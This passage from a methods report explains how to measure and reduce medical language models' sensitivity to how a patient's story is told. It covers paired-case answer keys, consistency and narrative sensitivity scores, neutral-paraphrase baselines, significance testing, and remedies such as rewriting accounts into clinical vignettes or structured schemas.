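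A medical version needs one change. A model that gets every real difference right but also sees a difference in every other question would have a contextual awareness of 0.5, which looks mediocre when the model has in fact failed every question that called for equal treatment. In medicine it is safer to give those questions a score of their own. For the man with diabetes, the key might look like this:

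| Question | Correct answers for apartment and car | Error from ignoring the car | Error from overreacting to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does he have? | Same: ketoacidosis | None | Blames alcohol for the vomiting |
| How urgent is it? | Same: emergency care now | None | Sends him to a shelter's clinic |
| Which drug does he need at home? | Same: insulin | None | Tablets |
| How should he store it? | Different | Three months' supply for the refrigerator | None |
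| What follow-up does he need? | Different | Routine visit, with a reminder by mail | Psychiatric referral only |

The model answers each question for both versions and gets credit only if both answers are right. One score covers questions whose correct answer is the same in both versions, and the other covers questions whose correct answer changes. A model that ignores social facts could score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while one that changes every answer could do the reverse. Averaging the scores would rate these models equally, so the scores have to stay separate. The change must also be the right one, because otherwise the switch to tablets would count as successful adaptation.

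The cases should also vary, because if the diagnosis always stayed the same and the follow-up always changed, a model could pass by learning that rule. Some cases should include a social fact that looks important but isn't, such as the lack of a refrigerator when a patient needs only a single injection, given on the spot. In others, the social fact should affect the diagnosis, as when a patient's damp apartment explains his cough. The text should state the fact outright, since a test that only hints at it through a name or a town measures how the model guesses a patient's circumstances.

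### Who should set the key

Past treatment decisions can't serve as the answer key for judging a model's advice. In *Revealing the impact of social circumstances on the selection of cancer therapy*, Sun, Zack and colleagues (2024) trained language models on social workers' notes about 2,496 breast cancer patients in San Francisco, with drug names hidden, to predict who had received targeted drugs. Given one patient who had received them and one who hadn't, the best model would rank the two correctly about 72% of the time. Sun and colleagues read this as a sign of disparities in treatment. Some of the pattern may be medical, because words about the risk of death were among the useful clues and could reflect how advanced the cancer was. The records mix sensible adaptation, unfairness and hidden medical facts, so a model graded against them would be rewarded for reproducing all three.

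Liver transplants pose a harsher version of the same problem. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* found that social and psychological facts, including unstable housing and the lack of a caregiver, were better than clinical features at predicting which patients got onto the waiting list. A patient with no caregiver may do badly after a transplant, which is a reason both for caution and for finding him a caregiver. The researchers say they don't want a tool that reproduces these waiting-list decisions.

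So people have to write the key, and its content depends on who they are. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, showed raters pairs of questions that differed in a patient's identity or circumstances, together with answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older Google medical model. The raters first judged whether the ideal answers would differ. Health equity experts said yes more often than physicians did. On a separate set of questions, members of the public reported bias in the model's answers more often than either group. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the public raters may have brought a wider range of experience, or may have reported bias as a precaution when a question was beyond their expertise.

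A majority vote doesn't settle such disagreements, because whether a medical claim is true depends on the evidence. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased, so a majority vote would have accepted it.

Different people should therefore write different parts of the answer key. Physicians can settle the diagnosis and urgency from the clinical facts, ideally before they see the social version. Clinicians and social workers who look after such patients should help settle treatment and follow-up, along with people who have lived with diabetes in a car and know whether the cooling pouch works. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) takes a similar community-centered approach to testing health chatbots, on the grounds that generic and translated benchmarks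 lose cultural meaning.

The follow-up answers also have to fit the resources available locally. In two comments in Bunce and colleagues' survey, clinicians wrote that the clinic didn't have the resources to help, and a plan that relies on a clinic refrigerator is a contextual error in a town without a clinic. Where informed people still disagree after discussion, the scoring should accept both answers or exclude the question, so that a model doesn't lose points for taking a side.

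## Scoring errors and stability on the same cases

When each version of a case is scored against an answer key, a model that gets the case right in one voice and wrong in two has made two errors and also given inconsistent answers. Average accuracy reflects the errors but not the inconsistency. Choudhury and Saha measured both on the same set of answers.

### Three models, three voices and three prompts

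Choudhury and Saha randomly selected 300 cases from the 1,000 retold exam questions published by Singh and colleagues, and used each case in its clinical, socioeconomic and cultural voices. Each case has the same correct option in all three voices.

They tested three models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so size was the main difference between them. Each model answered every version under three prompts. The zero-shot prompt asked for the best option and a brief explanation, and the few-shot prompt added two solved examples. The bias-aware prompt told the model to focus on the clinical evidence and to ignore writing style and background unless they were clinically relevant. The 900 texts, three prompts and three models produced 8,100 answers. Only 38 contained no valid option, and the researchers counted those as wrong.

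### Four scores from one set of answers

Suppose a test has M cases with K versions each. Let yᵢ be the right answer to case i, and ŷᵢⱼ the model's answer to version j of that case. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The four scores are:

accuracy = (1/MK) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ŷᵢⱼ = yᵢ]

counterfactual consistency = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ₁ = ŷᵢ₂ = … = ŷᵢK]

correct consistency = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢⱼ = yᵢ for every j]

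narrative sensitivity error = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢⱼ = yᵢ for some j but not for every j]

Accuracy is scored per answer, and the other three measures are scored per case. If the right answer is D and the model picks D, C and C, the case adds one right answer out of three to accuracy, nothing to either kind of consistency, and one case to the narrative sensitivity error. If the model picks C all three times, the case counts toward counterfactual consistency even though every answer is wrong.

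Counterfactual consistency suits only questions that have the same right answer in every version. If the question is how to store insulin, a model that correctly gives different advice to the man with a refrigerator and the man in the car gets no credit for consistency. Correct consistency and the narrative sensitivity error still work for such questions, as long as the answer key lists the right answer for each version.

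### The 7B model, case by case

Every case falls into one of four groups. A case is stable correct if all the answers are right, and narrative sensitive if some are right and some wrong. It is stable wrong if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and unstable wrong if the answers are all wrong but differ. Correct consistency is the share of cases that are stable correct, and narrative sensitivity error is the share that are narrative sensitive. All figures in the table are percentages.

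| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Stable correct | Narrative sensitive | Stable wrong | Unstable wrong | Counterfactual consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, zero-shot | 38.44 | 19.67 | 36.67 | 27.33 | 16.33 | 47.00 |
| 1.5B, few-shot | 38.67 | 18.00 | 42.33 | 20.67 | 19.00 | 38.67 |
| 1.5B, bias-aware | 39.89 | 17.33 | 43.00 | 21.67 | 18.00 | 39.00 |
| 3B, zero-shot | 48.78 | 27.33 | 42.33 | 18.00 | 12.33 | 45.33 |
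| 3B, few-shot | 42.67 | 22.67 | 40.33 | 16.33 | 20.67 | 39.00 |
| 3B, bias-aware | 48.56 | 28.00 | 39.67 | 18.67 | 13.67 | 46.67 |
| 7B, zero-shot | 56.33 | 40.33 | 32.00 | 17.00 | 10.67 | 57.33 |
| 7B, few-shot | 55.78 | 39.00 | 33.67 | 16.67 | 10.67 | 55.67 |
| 7B, bias-aware | 56.22 | 40.33 | 31.67 | 17.33 | 10.67 | 57.67 |

In the last row, the 300 cases split into 121 stable correct, 95 narrative sensitive, 52 stable wrong and 32 unstable wrong. Counterfactual consistency is the share of cases in the two stable groups, which is 173 of 300, or 57.67%. In nearly a third of those 173 cases, the model was always wrong in the same way.

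The sizes of the four groups also limit what accuracy can be. The model gives three right answers on each stable correct case and one or two on each narrative-sensitive case, so its accuracy must lie between 40.33 + 31.67/3 = 50.89% and 40.33 + 2 × 31.67/3 = 61.44%. Its actual accuracy was 56.22%, or 506 right answers out of 900. The stable correct cases account for 363 of these, which leaves 143 for the 95 narrative-sensitive cases. The model was therefore right in two voices for 48 of those cases and in one voice for the other 47.

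Of the 216 cases the model answered correctly in at least one voice, it answered 95 (44%) incorrectly in another. This share is more informative than the 31.67% of all cases, because it excludes cases the model got wrong in every voice. Under the zero-shot prompt, the share was 65% for the 1.5B model, 61% for the 3B model and 44% for the 7B model. It falls as model size increases, whereas the narrative sensitivity error rises from 36.67% to 42.33% and then falls to 32.00%.

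### Why one score is not enough

With the zero-shot prompt, the 1.5B model has higher counterfactual consistency than the 3B model (47.00% against 45.33%) and lower narrative sensitivity error. It appears more stable on these scores largely because it repeats wrong answers more often. It gave the same wrong answer throughout in 27.33% of cases, compared with 18.00% for the 3B model, and was right throughout much less often.

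The bias-aware prompt made the 1.5B model slightly more accurate but less consistent. Accuracy rose from 38.44% to 39.89% (13 more right answers out of 900), while consistency fell from 47.00% to 39.00% (24 fewer consistent cases out of 300). Most of that drop is hardly a loss, because 17 of the 24 came from a decline in stable wrong cases, but the model also had 7 fewer stable correct cases.

Choudhury and Saha found no significant difference in accuracy between the bias-aware and zero-shot prompts for any of the three models. The 7B model, for example, got 506 and 507 answers right. They didn't test the consistency results for significance, so it is unclear whether the 1.5B model's 8-point drop would recur with other cases. The solved examples didn't help much either, and the 3B model's accuracy was about 6 points lower with them.

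The next table compares the 7B model with three hypothetical models. The first always picks option A on a test whose correct answers are spread evenly across four letters. The second makes a new guess for each version of a case. The third answers the same 40% of cases correctly in every voice and guesses on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy | Stable correct | Narrative sensitive | Stable wrong | Unstable wrong |
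| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks A | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Always guesses | 25.0 | 1.6 | 56.3 | 4.7 | 37.5 |
| Knows 40%, guesses the rest | 55.0 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bias-aware | 56.2 | 40.3 | 31.7 | 17.3 | 10.7 |

The first two have the same accuracy, but one has no narrative sensitivity and the other has more than any real model in the experiment. The third is more troubling because its accuracy, correct consistency and narrative sensitivity error are all close to those of the 7B model, even though the patient's voice has no influence on it.

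Choudhury and Saha take a narrative-sensitive case as a sign that the model had enough information to answer correctly but didn't do so consistently. That is true of some cases, but a lucky guess produces the same pattern. Three random guesses among four options include at least one correct answer 58% of the time. The 7B model isn't simply guessing, since it repeats the same wrong answer about six times as often as random guessing would. Still, a narrative sensitivity error of about a third can't by itself show that the voice caused the answers to change.

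### Scatter and a directed penalty

When a model's answers differ between two voices, the changes may go equally in both directions or mostly against one voice. Let b be the number of cases that a model gets right in the clinical voice and wrong in a marked voice, c the number for which the reverse is true, and n the number of cases. Then

share of cases that change = (b + c)/n

directed penalty = (b − c)/n

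If b and c are both 50 in a test of 500 cases, a fifth of the cases change but the penalty is zero. With this pattern, called scatter, the model is unreliable, but patients who speak in the marked voice are no worse off on average. If b is 90 and c is 10, just as many cases change, but accuracy is now 16 points lower in the marked voice, which is a directed penalty. Both patterns call for a more reliable model, but a directed penalty is also unfair to one group of patients.

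*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a nearly pure case of scatter in four systems that answer questions about images of tissue. Rewording the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy.

Counting changed answers can make a biased model look almost unbiased. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 32B decide whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the person's gender. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did. But changing a man to a woman consistently shifted the model's preference toward "nurse", usually by too little to change the answer.

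The narrative sensitivity error combines random variation with any consistent penalty against one voice. Choudhury and Saha didn't test whether one voice did worse than another, but Singh and colleagues did, using the same 7B model on all 1,000 cases. The model averaged 55.8% across the three voices, close to the 56.3% in the smaller study.

Together, the two sets of results show that the model's errors include a good deal of scatter. In the larger set, accuracy was 7.8 points lower in the socioeconomic voice than in the clinical one, and 9.1 points lower in the cultural voice. If switching from the clinical voice had only ever turned right answers into wrong ones, at most 16.9% of cases (7.8 + 9.1) could have been narrative sensitive, but 32.0% were in the smaller study. So in a fair number of cases the model must have been right in the socioeconomic or cultural voice and wrong in the clinical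 one. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the smaller study used only 300 of the cases, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole 15-point gap.

### The accuracy gap and the worst-served voice

Singh and colleagues used the accuracy gap as their main measure of the directed penalty:

accuracy gap = A(clinical) − ½ [A(socioeconomic) + A(cultural)]

Here A is the accuracy on each voice. Scatter makes this estimate less precise but doesn't raise or lower it on average, because answers gained cancel answers lost.

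They also calculated a worst-voice gap, which replaces the average of the two marked voices with the lower one:

worst-voice gap = A(clinical) − min[A(socioeconomic), A(cultural)]

The worst-voice gap seems like the fairer measure, since an average can hide very poor accuracy on one group. But it is biased upward, because chance helps determine which voice has the lowest measured accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 55% on both marked voices, and chance makes each measured figure either 54% or 56% with equal probability. The lower of the two is 54% three times out of four, so it averages 54.5%, and the worst-voice gap is on average half a point too large.

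Singh and colleagues used a permutation null to find out how large a worst-voice gap chance alone could produce. For each question, they shuffled the labels "clinical", "socioeconomic" and "cultural" among the model's three results, then recalculated the gap over all questions. Repeating this many times gave the range of gaps to expect if the voice made no difference. The shuffled gaps averaged 0.5 points rather than zero because the measure is biased upward, and 95% of them were below 2.7 points. The smallest real gap, for Mistral 7B, was 6.9 points.

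Chance therefore can't explain the gaps, but it can easily affect which of the two marked voices comes out worst. The difference between the two was statistically significant in only four of the 12 models, and for Mistral 7B the cultural voice was worst by a single point. The shuffling also can't separate the effect of voice from that of other differences between the retellings.

The bias gets worse as the number of groups grows, which matters for tests with 30 or more patient labels. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group, and found that all six overstate them. For the variance between groups, they worked out the amount:

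expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The last term is sampling noise, and it is large when the groups are small. One simulation divided 5,000 people into 100 groups of 50 and gave every group a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. Ordinary 95% intervals for the variance excluded zero in all 1,000 repetitions. Intervals that subtracted the noise, including the extra noise from the resampling method, contained zero 99.7% of the time. A developer who relied on the ordinary intervals might try to fix a disparity that didn't exist and make the model worse for everyone.

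### How much changes under neutral rewording?

The most serious gap in Choudhury and Saha's design is the lack of a version that reworded a case without changing its voice. Without one, they had no noise floor, meaning the amount of change to expect when nothing relevant has changed.

Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases where gender should be irrelevant. In a separate test, they paraphrased one sentence instead, changing about as many words. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, so what looks like gender bias may mostly reflect sensitivity to wording. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small difference that is probably real.

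They then added matched paraphrases to the MedPerturb cases, in which an earlier team had altered patients' gender and style of language. In 120 statistical tests on two Llama models, these alterations had a larger effect than paraphrasing in five, all involving colorful language and the smaller model. With only 100 cases, the tests could have missed modest effects, and any paraphrase that accidentally changed a case's meaning would have made the effect of paraphrasing look too large. The result removes most of the evidence in MedPerturb that these models react more to gender than to paraphrasing, but it doesn't prove that they ignore gender.

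Running the same text several times isn't enough to isolate the effect of an edit, because a model may answer the same text consistently and still change its answers after any rewording. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with ordinary variation between runs, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when they compared the edits with paraphrases instead.

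Longer edits also need to be compared with a higher baseline rate of changed advice. Neutral paraphrases changed the smaller model's advice about managing at home in 6% to 14% of cases as the share of changed words rose from 5% to 60%. The marked retellings replace almost all of the wording and more than double the length, so a light paraphrase would set too low a baseline for them.

The best available floor for the three Qwen2.5 models comes from Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*. They had GPT-4o mini reword each of 100 MedQA questions in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, reordering the syntax or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Other models filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning, and a clinician audited the rest, which left about nine per question. They then counted the questions that a model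 answered correctly in at least one version and wrongly in another. They call this measure worst-case instability, and it uses the same formula as the narrative sensitivity error.

| Model | Neutral rewordings, about ten versions | Three voices, zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15% | 36.67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 42.33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18% | 32.00% |

For the 3B model, neutral rewording produces nearly as much instability as the change of voice. For the 7B model, it produces a little over half as much, or more than three-quarters as much at full precision, where the model's instability was 25%. Each extra version is another chance for the answer to change, so the floor set by neutral rewording would be lower with three versions than the table suggests.

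The two tests are only loosely comparable. They used different questions and prompts, and with 100 questions the uncertainty is 7 to 9 points in either direction. The neutral rewordings also include translations into lay language, which were among the most disruptive and are part of what makes a marked voice. The 1.5B model's low figure isn't reassuring, because the model answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Much of the narrative sensitivity in the smaller study is probably general instability, but these tests are not enough to estimate how much.

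### Other limits of the study

All three models are small and far less accurate than the leading systems. Accuracy and correct consistency both improved with size, but three models from one family can't show how far that trend continues.

Choudhury and Saha also relied on the dataset for the claim that the three versions of a case are medically equivalent, and had no physician check it. Physicians working with Singh and colleagues rated 100 of the 1,000 questions, which would include about 30 of the 300 in this sample. If a retelling weakens a decisive finding, a changed answer may be justified, but it still counts toward the narrative sensitivity error.

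The confidence intervals for accuracy are too narrow. The three answers to a case tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than three answers to different cases. For the 7B model with the zero-shot prompt, the published interval is 53.1% to 59.4%, about what 900 unrelated questions would give. Treating each case as a unit widens the interval to roughly 51.6% to 61.1%.

The comparisons between models have the same weakness, but the main one still holds. With the zero-shot prompt, the 7B model was right and the 3B model wrong on 174 texts, and the reverse was true on 106. If the three versions of each case carried no more information than one, only a third of these texts would count, but a split this uneven would still arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The few-shot advantage of the 3B model over the 1.5B model (170 texts against 134) was barely significant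 before this adjustment and probably would not be significant after it.

### A minimum protocol

To test a model for narrative anchoring, a clinic or researcher should write each case in at least three versions: the clinical voice, a marked voice and a neutral paraphrase. Clinicians should confirm that all three have the same facts and share one correct answer. The paraphrase should match the marked version in writer, temperature, length and amount of rewording.

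If the model will be used with some randomness, it should answer each version several times under those settings. Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated answers identical by always selecting the most probable option, even when its lead is so small that a slight change in wording could reverse it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more from question to question.

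The invented results below come from 500 cases, with one answer per version.

| Change from the clinical voice | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Cases that change | Directed penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral paraphrase | 40 | 36 | 15.2% | 0.8 points |
| Marked voice | 80 | 40 | 24.0% | 8.0 points |

In this example, most of the answer changes would have happened under any rewording, but nearly all of the accuracy loss comes from the marked voice. If the paraphrase had also lowered accuracy by 7 points, the voice would explain very little of the loss. The report should give the accuracy for each version, the accuracy gap, and the four-way breakdown of cases. Two models' narrative sensitivity errors are comparable only if both models answered the same number of versions.

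McNemar's test shows whether a penalty could be due to chance. It uses only the cases that the model got right in one version and wrong in the other. If the version made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, so the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. For 40 losses and 36 gains, this would happen about 73% of the time, so there is no evidence of a penalty. For 80 losses and 40 gains, it would happen less than 0.1% of the time. The test should also be used to compare the marked voice directly with the neutral paraphrase, since that comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the voice. McNemar's test can't detect scatter, because equal losses and gains show no penalty even when there are 100 of each.

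Bootstrap intervals show how large the penalty might be. The researcher draws 500 cases at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the penalty. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the invented example, it would run from about 4 to 12 points. Each draw has to take a whole case with all its versions and repeated answers, because these form a group, and Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the standard error three times too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions. It also checks its analysis by comparing two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

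A test of several voices or labels also needs a correction for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies this correction and can resample by case.

The number of cases should depend on the smallest penalty that would matter. If about 24% of cases change between versions, as in the example, a test needs about 750 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point penalty. With 300 cases, it would detect that penalty less than half the time.

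## What reduces the effect, and at what cost

A remedy can narrow the accuracy gap by helping patients who speak in a marked voice, or by giving worse answers to patients described in the clinical voice. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is leveling down. The gap alone can't reveal it, because the gap depends only on the difference between two changes:

change in gap = change in clinical accuracy − change in marked accuracy

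If clinical accuracy falls by 5 points and marked accuracy does not change, the gap narrows by 5 points, but no patient is better off.

Singh and colleagues tested eight remedies on their 1,000 retold exam cases. The averages below cover 11 of their 12 models, excluding the medical model OpenBioLLM, which couldn't produce the intermediate text that some remedies need.

| Method | Clinical voice | Marked voices | Overall | Gap (points) |
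| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 57.9% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 61.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 57.6% | 8.5 |
| Reasoning and instruction together | 66.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 7.7 |
| Rewriting as a clinical vignette | 63.3% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 4.7 |
| Fixed schema | 56.4% | 51.5% | 53.1% | 4.9 |
| Schema plus reasoning | 55.4% | 51.3% | 52.7% | 4.1 |
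| Schema plus tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 50.8% | 4.0 |
| Original story plus schema | 62.6% | 56.1% | 58.3% | 6.5 |

### Reasoning first, or ignoring the voice

Telling the models to think step by step raised overall accuracy by 3.7 points, but accuracy rose almost as much for the clinical voice as for the marked ones, so the gap barely changed. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gap widened from about 14 points to 16 because nearly all of the improvement was in the clinical voice.

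*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports a similar result for anchoring in the original sense, where a model's answer follows a number it has just seen. In general models tested outside medicine, larger reasoning budgets didn't reduce this anchoring. Asking the models to restate the number before answering reduced it on all five test items, but five items are too few for a significant result, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3.

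The instruction to ignore the voice came before the case and began, "Ignore how the patient describes their symptoms." It removed 14% of the gap. On average, the gap narrowed only because accuracy on the clinical voice fell by 1.3 points, while accuracy on the marked voices stayed at 54.7%. Mistral Small is the clearest example. Its gap narrowed by about 2 points because its accuracy fell more on the clinical voice (5.3 points) than on the socioeconomic (2.5) and cultural (4.3) voices.

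The instruction's wording may partly explain the harm. In most of medicine, the patient's description of the symptoms is the main evidence, and a model that followed the instruction literally would discount that description. Llama 3.2 3B, however, gained 4.8 points on the socioeconomic voice and lost nothing on the clinical one. Choudhury and Saha tried milder wording on three Qwen2.5 models and found no significant difference in accuracy.

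Combining the instruction with step-by-step reasoning worked better than either alone. The gap fell to 7.7 points, and average accuracy in both kinds of voice was higher than with a direct answer.

### Telling models to disregard irrelevant social facts

An instruction can also target social facts instead of the voice. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested such an instruction on six leading models of late 2025, each at its highest reasoning setting.

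The study used two epilepsy cases. In the first, a patient has fallen to the ground, shaken uncontrollably and lost consciousness three times, and has a normal brain scan and a normal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). The affluent version describes a male banker from Texas. The marginalized version describes an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes who "smells terrible". The correct diagnosis in both versions is epilepsy. In the second case, a patient with known epilepsy has had one seizure in the past year despite taking medication, and the correct answer is to adjust the medication.

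The added instruction was to think about the answer "after all irrelevant facts are removed". Each model answered every version ten times with the instruction and ten times without it, for 480 answers in all. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers for the affluent patient, then for the marginalized one.

| Model | Diagnosis, no instruction | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment, no instruction | Treatment, with instruction |
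| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| All six | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

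On average, the instruction narrowed the gap from 45 to 27 points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment, mostly by helping the marginalized patient. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 account for nearly all the improvement in diagnosis. Across the other four models, the diagnostic gap narrowed from 42.5 to 40 points.

Some gaps also narrowed partly because models did worse for the affluent patient. Grok 4.1's 60-point diagnostic gap disappeared mainly because it stopped diagnosing the banker correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's treatment gap narrowed from 80 points to 10 partly for the same reason, and its correct diagnoses of the marginalized patient fell from three to none. With ten answers per cell, that fall could easily be chance, unlike Gemini's rise from none to ten.

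The two versions of each patient differ in sex, origin, job and appearance at once, so the gap can't be attributed to social class. Some of these details are also medically relevant. For example, functional seizures, which look like epileptic ones but aren't caused by abnormal electrical activity in the brain, are more common in women, and a normal EEG may lead a model to suggest them. Bhansali and colleagues also relied on each model to identify the irrelevant facts. Gemini and GPT-5.2 evidently did this well in these two cases, but that is little evidence of how they would do across the many cases a hospital sees.

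If a prompt named the facts to ignore, the model would not have to decide which ones to ignore. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) ran a label-swap test in which every prompt told the model to disregard race, language, insurance, housing and similar facts. The unlabeled baseline had the same instruction, so the test can measure the bias that remains despite the instruction, but not how much the instruction helps.

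### Rewriting the patient's account

Singh and colleagues got their best result by having the model rewrite the patient's account as a short third-person clinical vignette, rather than by adding an instruction about the account. In a fresh prompt, they then gave the same model only the vignette, the question and the lettered options, and it picked one.

This halved the gap, from 9.8 points to 4.7. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on the marked voices and fell by 1.2 on the clinical voice, so about three-quarters of the narrowing came from better answers to the marked voices and the rest from worse answers to the clinical one. The gap narrowed in all 11 models, significantly in eight, and overall accuracy fell only in Ministral 8B. Answers to the clinical and marked versions of a case also agreed more often in every model. For the shopkeeper with dementia, the number of models that chose the right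 diagnosis rose from two to eight in the cultural voice and from two to five in the socioeconomic one.

Accuracy for patients in the marked voices was 58.6% both with rewriting and with step-by-step reasoning about their original words. For the clinical voice, accuracy was 4.3 points higher with reasoning than with rewriting. Rewriting has the smaller gap between voices largely because it helps the clinical voice less. A hospital that cares most about the number of correct answers would choose reasoning, while one that cares most about equal treatment, or about getting the same answer however a case is described, has a reason to choose rewriting.

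Rewriting and step-by-step reasoning might also reduce the effect more together than either does alone, because the models in the rewriting test chose an answer letter without reasoning first. Singh and colleagues did not test rewriting followed by step-by-step reasoning.

### Invented details and lost facts

To find out what rewriting does to the facts, an automatic judge compared 3,600 rewrites with the accounts they came from.

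| Voice of the original account | Clinical facts kept | Relevant details added, per rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical | 96% | 0.7 |
| Socioeconomic | 84% | 3.1 |
| Cultural | 81% | 2.5 |

The rewrites of the marked voices lost almost a fifth of the clinical facts and gained two or three that the patient had never stated or implied. About 30% of these additions were stock negatives, such as "no fever" or "no chest pain", about symptoms nobody had asked about. Another 12% to 20% were an age or sex. Exam vignettes nearly always open with the patient's age, but half of the marked retellings only hint at it, so a model imitating the format has to supply a number. Some rewrites also contained invented measurements.

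An invented negative finding, such as "no chest pain", may do no harm on an exam, and could even help if the model fills in what usually goes with the disease it already suspects. In a clinic, the next reader may assume the patient said it and not ask about chest pain, a risk that the improvement in exam accuracy doesn't reflect.

The rewriting prompt also told the model to drop financial worries, insurance, work and family pressures, and emotions, but to keep details of smoking, travel, exposures at work and any home remedies. A discharge plan needs some of the dropped information, so the rewritten text is safer to use alongside the original than in place of it.

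OpenBioLLM could not do the task. Its accuracy fell by 37.9 points under rewriting, to about 10%, which is so far below guessing that it must have mostly failed to give a usable answer. Including it in the average turns a 2.2-point gain in overall accuracy from rewriting into a 1.2-point loss. Excluding it is reasonable for judging the idea, since a hospital would notice a failure this large, but the result shows the need to test the exact model that will do the rewriting. MedGemma, also a medical model, could do the task, so being a medical model doesn't in itself explain the failure.

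### Why a fixed schema did worse

With a schema, the model fills in a form with set fields for the patient's age, sex, chief complaint, onset, symptoms present and absent, vital signs, examination, test results, medications and history, and then answers from the form alone. Compared with rewriting, this removes the patient's voice more thoroughly, but it left a gap of about the same size, and overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower.

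Malformed output explains very little of the difference. The models produced valid forms 90% to 99% of the time, and in cases where all three forms were valid, rewriting still led in all 11 models, by an average of 6.8 points.

Lost information is a better explanation. The valid forms kept only 75% of the facts in the account, and fewer than one in 50 kept them all. The missing facts were mostly context, such as the details of an exposure, a negative finding, or which kind of scan produced a result. Prose can include facts that don't fit any field in a form. The instructions made the loss worse by telling the model to remove home remedies and herbal tea, while the rewriting prompt told it to keep them. An herb can interact with a drug or damage the liver, so a remedy can be the most important fact in the case.

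The form may also be harder to use even when it's complete, because models are trained on far more clinical prose than clinical forms. The test that gave models the original story plus the schema offers a little evidence on this. Restoring the story raised overall accuracy from 53.1% to 58.3%, so most of the loss came from what the form left out, but it also brought back part of the gap.

Later steps could not recover facts that the schema had left out. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the model had the patient's full account, but lowered it by 0.4 points when the model had only the schema. Adding tools brought accuracy down to 50.8%. Compared with a direct answer, the version with tools cut the gap between the clinical and marked voices by more than half, but accuracy fell on both, by 11.0 points on the clinical voice and by 5.2 points on the marked voices, which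 the method was supposed to help.

### The three-agent pipeline of July 2026

An earlier version of the same research recommended this kind of system. *Same Facts, Different Diagnosis* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, July 2026) described a pipeline of three agents, meaning separate calls to the model with separate jobs. The first agent turned the patient's story into a schema. Ordinary software then added the output of simple tools, including a lab interpreter, five risk calculators and a list of 47 drugs. The second agent used the schema and tool output to reason to an answer, without seeing the story. The third extracted the answer letter if the second did not give one clearly.

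Across seven models, the pipeline reduced the worst-voice gap from between 6.4 and 15.1 points to between −0.4 and 3.7. The paper described the loss of accuracy as modest for most models. The later version, which includes five of the seven models, didn't reproduce this result. Its schema with tools left worst-voice gaps of 3.1 to 5.3 points. Differences in prompts or software could explain the change.

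The July version also reported that step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 21 points, but in the later version it raised accuracy by almost 4 points. A technical fault, such as cutting answers off before the final answer letter, may have made reasoning look like a poor alternative to the pipeline.

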